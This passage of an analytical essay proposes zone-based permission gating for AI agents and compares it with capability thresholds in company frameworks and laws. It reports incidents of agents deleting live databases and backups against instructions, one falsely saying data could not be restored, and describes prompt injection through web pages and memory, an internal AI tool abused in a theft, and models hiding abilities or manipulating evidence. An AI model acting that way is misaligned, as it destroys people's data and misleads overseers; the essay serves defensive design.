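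An agent can also act through another agent. Suppose one agent may only read customers' complaints but can send requests to a billing agent that issues refunds. If the billing agent carries out every request, the complaints agent can in effect issue refunds, even though it has no credential for the payment system. The company should put the complaints agent in the billing agent's zone, or have a gateway check each request against the permissions of the agent that made it.

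Hostile text can also change the zone during a task. An agent certified to read only text written by staff may start with staff documents and then open a web page to check an address. From that moment it may be following a stranger's instructions. An agent that pays a bill before reading the page is therefore safer than one that reads the page first. A gateway could enforce the safer order by withdrawing the payment credential as soon as outside text enters the session. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the gateway has to treat those notes as outside text too, or the stranger's instructions could take effect in a later session.

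The certificate may also go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that the system in use is the same system that was tested. After certification, an agent may choose new tools or sources, other agents may join it, and its stored memory may change its behaviour without an announced update. Richard and colleagues want test evidence to expire under defined conditions, so under their approach the decision to let an agent work is never final. They also want a named owner for the uncertainty that remains.

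### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a business community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides online programming tools. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. It still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could.

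This was a failure of both classification and the boundary. The agent's development work and the live data shared one database, so the company had no separate, lower-risk place for the agent to make mistakes. The code freeze was a sensible temporary change of zone, but it existed only as an instruction to the model. If declaring a freeze had withdrawn the agent's permission to write to the database, the deletion would have failed. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, which is a simple form of zoning. The agent's mistake about the backup is another reason not to let an agent report the state of its own surroundings.

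The boundary failed at PocketOS, a start-up, in April 2026. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, was doing a routine task. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a site for programmers, reports that the agent found a key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) also says the deletion took nine seconds.

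A certificate check at the start of the task would not have prevented this, because the agent began in a place where it was allowed to work. The database would have had to reject the key when an agent not certified for that zone tried to use it. Even a correct classification might have been too mild, since an assessor who knew the company had backups could have treated deletion as a minor harm. Backups can reduce risk the way ventilation does, but only if the agent cannot switch them off.

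Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that three months later another agent, Claude Opus 5, mistook a developer's live database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. The classification may have been clear to the developer, but the agent had permission to act in both places and had to work out for itself which one it was in. If its credential had opened only the test database, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

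A place can also become more hazardous simply because people work there. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season of television, destroying months of editing. On the first day of editing, the same deletion would have destroyed one day's work. If someone had classified the server correctly that day and never reviewed it, the classification would have badly understated the hazard by the end of editing.

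Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such accidents, in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count also doesn't give a failure rate, because that would require the number of tasks agents completed. For Waymo's cars, miles driven provide that denominator.

### An attacker who is already inside

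The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was a harder case for zoning. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes the steps from Binance's incident report:

- **June:** An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
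- **September:** Someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- **20 October:** From the compromised computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** With stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they took 233.46 million units of the currency XRP, and then moved on to others.

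Binance had installed the AI tool, so it did not need to break in. A certificate would have confirmed that it was the right tool, but checking its identity would not have shown who was giving it orders. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* described the company's own AI as part of the attack.

Zoning might have helped at one step of the attack. If a tool can take orders from an ordinary engineer's laptop and act on a wallet developer's machine, the two computers are effectively one place, and the laptop needs the stricter class. Under that rule, Binance could have barred the tool from the wallet developers' machines, or let it take orders for those machines only from a few closely guarded computers. The attackers would then have needed another route, which they might well have found given their five months of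 preparation.

Zone-based gating would probably not have stopped the last step, which needed only a script and stolen credentials. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that anyone had obtained the wallets' private keys. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys as long as the signing service accepted their requests. A limit on the service could have reduced the loss, whoever sent the requests. The attackers took nearly a million XRP a second, so a cap of one million an hour would have stopped them after about a second. A large exchange may need a much higher cap for ordinary withdrawals, but even 20 million an hour would have prevented more than 90% of the XRP loss.

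### What a working scheme needs

The classification has to stay up to date while the agent works. Some changes are predictable, such as a quarterly test with real customer records, and the operator can schedule a temporary zone for them, as a tanker depot does. Others need a monitor that watches for outside text, new keys in a folder, failed backups and new connections to other agents. The monitor must read from records that the agent can't change.

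The faster things can go wrong, the faster the monitor must be. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes that when agents run experiments at large research facilities, the whole cycle of measuring, deciding and acting should take at most a tenth of the time in which the process changes noticeably. If a crack takes 100 milliseconds to grow by the smallest visible amount, the cycle must take no more than 10 milliseconds. By the same rule, a monitor meant to interrupt the nine-second deletion at PocketOS would have to react within 0.9 seconds. No human approver is that quick, so the agent must already lack the permission when it attempts the deletion.

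When a place's class rises above the level the agent is certified for, the agent must lose its permission automatically. If the gateway checks the class only when it issues a credential, this happens too slowly. If credentials last an hour and the class changes at a random moment, the agent keeps its old permission for another 30 minutes on average. At one action a second, it could take 1,800 more actions in that time. With one-minute credentials, the average falls to 30 actions. If the gateway checks the class before every action, only an action already under way can continue under the old permission.

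The agent should also lose its permission if the monitor fails, just as a mining machine loses power when its monitor fails. Otherwise an attacker could disable the monitor so that the agent keeps its permission. Raising a class can be automatic, but a person should confirm that the hazard has gone before the class is lowered again.

An agent that suddenly loses permission may leave a task half done. For example, an agent might be moving 12,000 customers to a new billing system when the class rises after it has moved 7,000. If it stops there, some customers may get two bills and others none. A database can often group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but it can't recall emails the agent has already sent.

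Someone must therefore choose stopping points for each task in advance, and the agent may also need a second, much narrower credential for reaching the nearest one. In the billing example, this credential might allow the agent only to finish processing the current customer or restore the old records. Queensland's rule for moving a stranded machine is a good model because it allows movement to safety, under continuous watch and below a fixed limit, but no further coal cutting. The narrow credential must be acceptable in the stricter zone; otherwise, a person or a conventional program must take over.

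Under Le Houx's rule, an agent immediately returns control to a human if its data fall outside the range in which its model is reliable, or if its calculations become too slow. This works when a scientist is at the controls. In an office at three in the morning, handing over control may leave nobody in charge, so the agent has to default to a state that is safe to leave until someone arrives. Stopping some agents, such as one that keeps a hospital's cooling system running, is itself dangerous. Like the mine's main fan, these agents need an alarm and a replacement before anyone switches them off.

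The last requirement is a record of exceptions. Staff will sometimes need an agent to work in a place it isn't certified for, for instance to repair a system after an attack. A permit could name the task, the approver, the extra precautions and the end time. The gateway should enforce the end time, because people often forget to withdraw temporary access. The record should also include every automatic loss of permission, so the operator can see which boundaries cause the most trouble.

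### Delay and the pressure to bypass

Most of these measures will sometimes stop agents for no good reason. Suppose a company's agents perform 2,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly stops 1 per cent of them. Staff then handle 20 false alarms a day, which take five hours at 15 minutes each. If a real rise in class happens once a month, there are about 600 false alarms for every real one. Employees will soon restore permissions without checking the alarm, or give the agent a permanent exception, as in the hangar with the uncertified floor cleaner.

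Attackers could exploit the alarms as well. If outside text makes an agent lose its payment credential, someone could delay a company's payments by sending it a stream of emails. The company can avoid this by having one agent read outside text and another make payments, with only a few checked fields passing between them.

Smaller zones also reduce disruption. Queensland lets a mine divide a NERZ into sub-zones, so that gas at one boundary cuts the power only in the nearest sub-zone. A company could similarly stop an agent's work on one customer's account without stopping it on the others. Permanent boundaries are even less disruptive. A test database with its own credential causes no alarms and requires no monitor, and it would probably have prevented the accidents that Lemkin and Antipov described. Live classification is worth the interruptions and monitoring mainly where the hazard comes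 and goes.

Even good monitors don't help much if an organisation treats their alarms as routine. Resources Review reported that Queensland was tightening its methane rules from 6 January 2020, with extra monitors in the airways that carry gas away from longwall faces. That May, an explosion at the Grosvenor mine severely burned five miners. A board of inquiry found that the mine had been producing coal faster than its drainage system could remove the gas, and that methane had repeatedly exceeded 2.5 per cent in the preceding weeks. The mine had reported those readings and gone back to cutting coal. Someone outside the team that depends on an agent's output should read the record of its alarms and exceptions, and have the authority to stop its work.

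## Zones compared with limits on capability

Zoning restricts an agent when someone wants to use it in a particular place. Most existing rules for powerful AI restrict the model instead. A capability limit takes effect when a model can do certain things, or when a proxy such as the amount of computing used to train it passes a set figure. The limit then applies wherever anyone uses the model. Explosion protection has no close equivalent, because it restricts a motor only when someone wants to run it near gas, however powerful the motor is.

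### What companies and laws measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that sets four thresholds for catastrophic risks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from. The other two concern AI systems that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and systems that automate research.

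For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic's plan includes filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and security for the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, and needs them during development too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar abilities and for manipulating people. It relies on early-warning tests that should show when a model is approaching one of these levels.

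Lawmakers mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, whereas most capability tests require a working model. The EU AI Act, which separately lists high-risk uses, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper by the research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three laws.

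| Scheme | What it measures | What it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous abilities, access to sensitive assets, pace of AI progress | Safeguards, security, published risk analysis | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Dangerous abilities, at two levels | Safeguards before release or during development | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group |
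| Google DeepMind | Dangerous abilities | Protection against theft; a safety argument before release | Internal governance bodies |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, cyber security, incident reports | European Commission, which can also designate smaller models |
| California | Over 10²⁶ operations; revenue over $500 million for the strictest duties | Published safety framework, incident reports | Developer applies the test; attorney general enforces |
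| New York | Over 10²⁶ operations | Published safety framework, incident reports | Developer applies the test; state authorities enforce |

Compute is easy to count, but it becomes a worse proxy for capability every year because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose efficiency triples each year, a rate Anthropic uses in an example. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, well below California's threshold. After a little over two years, it would need less than 10²⁵ and fall below the European threshold too. The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly makes up for this.

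Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI explains that under the first version of the policy, from 2023, the company had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development. This is a reasonable argument about the industry's total risk, but a refinery would be unlikely to accept a similar one from the maker of a pressure gauge.

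Anthropic's policy sets "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for sabotage in effect combines a capability threshold with a zone. It applies to AI systems that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore meet the threshold inside a major AI company without meeting it as a school's homework helper.

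### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably involve automated research.

For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would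 bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

This turned out to be difficult to measure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's statements over several months. In August, the company reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

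METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

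On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is going and the second is about a single model.

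A factor of 1.97 is 98.5 per cent of Anthropic's threshold. MSHA would send a mine circuit that close to its limit for a spark test, but there is no such test for the pace of research. Outsiders can't check the company's judgement very well either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

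Counting expected progress in the threshold is still sensible. Anthropic warned in its first filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. A forecast can give a research programme early warning, as a methane detector does in a mine.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have other AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble. The policy doesn't require the company to stop or slow down, but on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive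 and said that no safety or security incident had triggered it.

A water company could learn very little from this about whether to give an agent access to its billing records. The threshold concerns how fast one developer is progressing, so crossing it does not change any agent's permissions outside that developer's offices.

### Four cases

The two approaches catch different things, as four hypothetical cases show.

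| Case | Zones | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|
| Modest agent that can change a live database | Catch it | Miss it |
| Very capable agent that can only read | Admit it | May restrict it |
| Criminal running a downloaded model | Mostly miss it | Can catch it only before release |
| Capable model in its developer's laboratory | Catch it if the assessor is independent | Catch it if the developer applies its own policy |

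The modest agent might use a small, cheap model that is far below any company's capability threshold and took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. It can still delete every customer record, as has happened at several companies. Only the zone matters here, because the harm depends on the agent's credential and requires no special ability. Anthropic's sabotage threshold would not cover this harm even if the model were stronger, because that threshold concerns raising the odds of a global catastrophe.

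Suppose a law firm lets one of the most capable models read its old contracts and answer the partners' questions. The agent can't change files or send messages outside the firm. Zone-based gating would admit it, because this is a fairly low-risk zone. Capability limits would treat the model as dangerous even though it has little opportunity to do harm here, and filters meant to stop weapons research might occasionally refuse a question about a chemical company's contract. But the decision to admit the agent is right only if its access really is read-only. If the software that holds the contracts has a flaw that lets a reader write, a very capable agent is more likely to find it than a weaker one.

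A criminal who downloads a model's weights and runs it on his own computers never applies for a certificate, so nobody can refuse him one. A zoned system would deny his agent a credential, as it would any stranger's, but he may have already stolen one. He also needs no permission to use the model to plan a fraud.

Capability limits can cover open-weight models, but only if the developer finds the dangerous ability before publishing the weights. Once someone has downloaded them, the developer can't recall them or stop that person from removing the safeguards. European law exempts open-source models from some duties, but it addresses part of this problem by withholding the exemption from models that pose systemic risk. Compute thresholds will miss a small model that is good at one harmful task.

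The developer's own laboratory may be the most hazardous place to deploy a model, because a model there can affect how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those whose goals differ from what their developer intended) as unlikely to arise from customers' use compared with use within the company.

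Capability thresholds work well for a developer's internal use of a model because the developer is the first to know about the model. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would come too late, though California does require the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Zones would work too, and Anthropic recommends some of the same measures, such as dividing up internal systems and reviewing the code that models write. Both approaches are weak because the developer owns the place, makes the agent and does the assessment, whereas European rules bar a notified body from assessing a product it designed.

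### Access or ability

Supporters of zones can argue that the same ability is harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Khlaaf made a version of this argument in 2023, complaining that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it operates. Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from alignment. An agent that does exactly what its developer intended can still harm people, so evidence of alignment can't replace an assessment of where the agent will work.

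Places also tend to change more slowly than models. A table of bank details is sensitive this year and will be next year, whichever model reads it. Capability limits need frequent revision. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. According to its change log, one clarified what doubling the rate of progress means and another revised the threshold for novel weapons.

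The best reply is that a place's contents may stay the same while its defences get weaker. The software protecting the bank details kept out last year's attackers, but next year's models may get through. A practical objection is that only a handful of developers make the most capable models, while millions of organisations would have to classify their systems, and many of them manage even their passwords badly. A limit set by the developer also protects the customers of the most careless organisations.

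The argument for capability limits starts from harms that need no authorised access. Someone could use a model to get help with a biological weapon, or to write a thousand convincing scam letters to pensioners, and no site operator could refuse the request. Nobody can zone the whole internet, because nobody runs it. A public forum can't demand a certificate from every visitor without also deciding who is human.

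Defenders of zones can answer that most plans have to pass through a controlled place. A would-be poisoner needs materials, and a supplier can check who is ordering them. A fraudster needs a bank to accept the transfer. This is a good answer for harms that depend on scarce goods or payments, though it relies on every supplier being careful. It fails when words alone cause the harm, for example when a model persuades someone to harm himself.

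A second weakness of capability limits, which Anthropic itself emphasises, is that one developer's restraint does not stop another from releasing a similar model. The limit then only delays the release of such a model, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the other developers are.

### Barriers that a better model can defeat

Methane still ignites at about 0.3 millijoules, as it did when Wheeler tested it in his wooden box in 1913, so a circuit that was safe when MSHA approved it is still safe if nobody has damaged or altered it. Unlike current in a circuit, a capable agent may look for a way round a gateway because the gateway is blocking its task, or because an attacker has told it to.

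The most important difference between the two fields is that an AI deployment zone's rating holds only up to a stated level of capability, just as a lock's rating depends on the burglar's tools. An engineer can rate a resistor permanently because its behaviour has known physical limits. A gateway is software, which usually contains undiscovered mistakes, so how well it holds depends on the skill of whoever is looking for them.

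Events in 2026 show that the search for software flaws is getting easier. In October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web (2026) reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. An assessor who certified a gateway written in PHP that September would have relied on software with two critical flaws that hardly anyone knew about.

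Defenders can benefit too. In the same episode, the researchers reported the flaws and the maintainers fixed them. According to SC Media UK (2026) in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, by 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. A more capable model weakens a barrier only until the barrier's owner has used an equally capable model to find and repair the flaws.

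A rating can fail suddenly when a more capable model replaces the old one, even if the gateway, task and credentials stay the same. Suppose that an agent runs 10,000 sessions a day behind a gateway with one hidden flaw. The old model gets through the flaw by accident in one session in a million, or about once every 100 days. The new model detects the flaw and gets through in one session in 1,000, or ten times a day.

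Sharing a barrier makes this worse. If 10,000 agents use the same certified gateway, a new model that can defeat one copy can defeat all of them, possibly in the same week.

Physical limits, such as the undersized chlorine pump, don't depend on how capable the agent is. But an agent could persuade a technician to install a bigger pump, so it must not be able to reach the people who can change a physical limit. The £15,000 account in the purchasing example is only partly independent of capability, because it relies on the bank's software.

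### A rule that combines the two

If a barrier's rating depends on capability, the certificate should state which capability. The matching rule for agents then gets a second condition. Let *b* be the highest capability against which someone has tested the barrier, and *m* the capability of the strongest model that might try to get through it. As before, *d* is what the place demands on an axis and *c* is the agent's rating on that axis:

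admit the agent only if *c* ≥ *d* on every axis, and *b* ≥ *m*

The value of *m* depends on who can influence the requests that reach the gateway. If the gateway accepts requests only from one agent inside the company, and no outsider can influence that agent, *m* is that agent's capability. If strangers can reach the gateway over the internet, *m* is the capability of the best model a stranger could obtain. A company that uses a weak agent can therefore still need a barrier that holds against a strong one.

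When a new model pushes *m* above *b*, the operator should treat the barrier as a non-countable fault. A place can then stay open during retesting only if it has a second, independent limit. The purchasing agent's original design would have to stop, because all its controls are in the gateway. The redesigned version could keep working while someone retested the gateway, because the separate account still caps the loss.

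A single number for capability is a simplification, since one model may be better at finding flaws in databases and another at deceiving staff. In practice, the assessor would give the strongest available model the gateway's code and an ordinary agent's credentials, and test whether it can get through. The assessor would use general benchmark scores only to decide when to repeat the test. Training compute is too crude even for that, because a smaller, newer model may be better at getting through the gateway than a larger, older one.

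A model's failed attempt is only moderately good evidence that it lacks the ability. Anthropic lists as limitations of its own risk assessment that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model might therefore leave a flaw alone in the test and use it later. Having human experts work alongside the model would add a safety margin, much as MSHA's assessors do when they multiply a circuit's energy by 1.5.

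### How long a test stays valid

A criminal's best tool is often a model with downloadable weights, because no company can monitor his use of it or close his account. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one was about six months behind.

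This gap sets a deadline. Suppose that an assessor tests a barrier against the best closed model of the day. Let *g* be the gap in months, *t* the time until the next test, and *r* the time it then takes to repair what the test finds. Open models overtake the tested level after *g* months, but the repairs are in place only after *t* + *r* months. So:

months of exposure = *t* + *r* − *g*, or zero if this is negative

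If the barrier is tested yearly, repairs take a month and the gap is three months, then for 10 months of every 12 criminals could use stronger models than the last test covered. Testing every two months and finishing repairs in two weeks would leave no exposure, with two weeks to spare. The explosion-protection practice of certifying a design and then selling it for years would not work for an internet-facing gateway.

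The gap in cyber security may be more relevant than the gap in general ability. Epoch AI (2026) put the cyber gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. With a gap of six and a half months, the yearly test would still leave the barrier exposed for six and a half months. A cautious operator would plan for the shorter of the two gaps, because both figures are snapshots and a single release could change them. Criminals also use closed models through stolen or resold accounts, which reduces the gap to zero, and the operator has to rely on the model's provider to notice the misuse.

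A company has much more control over its own agents. If its supplier releases a better model but still offers the old one, the company can keep using it until someone has tested the gateway against the new model.

### The four cases again

For the modest agent with access to a live database, the combined rule has the same result as zones alone. The agent has no certificate for the place, so it gets no credential. The new condition matters when the company later replaces the cheap model behind the agent with a stronger one. An operator who checked only the agent's tasks and credentials would see no change, but the barrier's certificate may no longer cover the agent.

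The law firm can admit its very capable agent if someone has tested the read-only permission against a model that strong. If nobody has, the firm must assume that the agent can also change and delete contracts, and classify the place accordingly. The firm might then give the agent a copy of the contracts on a separate computer, so that an agent that got around the read-only permission could damage only the copy. The firm would not have to use a weaker model to protect the originals.

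The rule helps against the criminal by giving potential victims a schedule for testing and repairing their barriers. It does nothing about harms that need no access to anyone's system, so developers still have to test for dangerous abilities before they publish weights. They have to consider a longer period in this test than in others, because people will keep improving a published model with new tools and further training. A developer can withdraw a closed model the same day it proves more dangerous than expected, but can't recall published weights.

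The laboratory is the hardest case because a new model exists there first, before any barrier could have been tested against it. The developer has to begin with limits that don't depend on capability, such as running the model on a computer with no network connection, and let it attack copies of the laboratory's barriers there. The model should get access to the real training code only after these tests, one system at a time.

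This takes time that a developer in a race may not want to spend. Nolan reports that Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help develop the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Two weeks may be enough to attack a few gateways, but probably not to repair and retest them.

The developer also shouldn't be the only judge of the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could choose which barriers the model attacks and watch it try. Anthropic warns that at this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. The evaluators would therefore need records that the model has never been able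 to edit, and the authority to keep it disconnected until they are satisfied.
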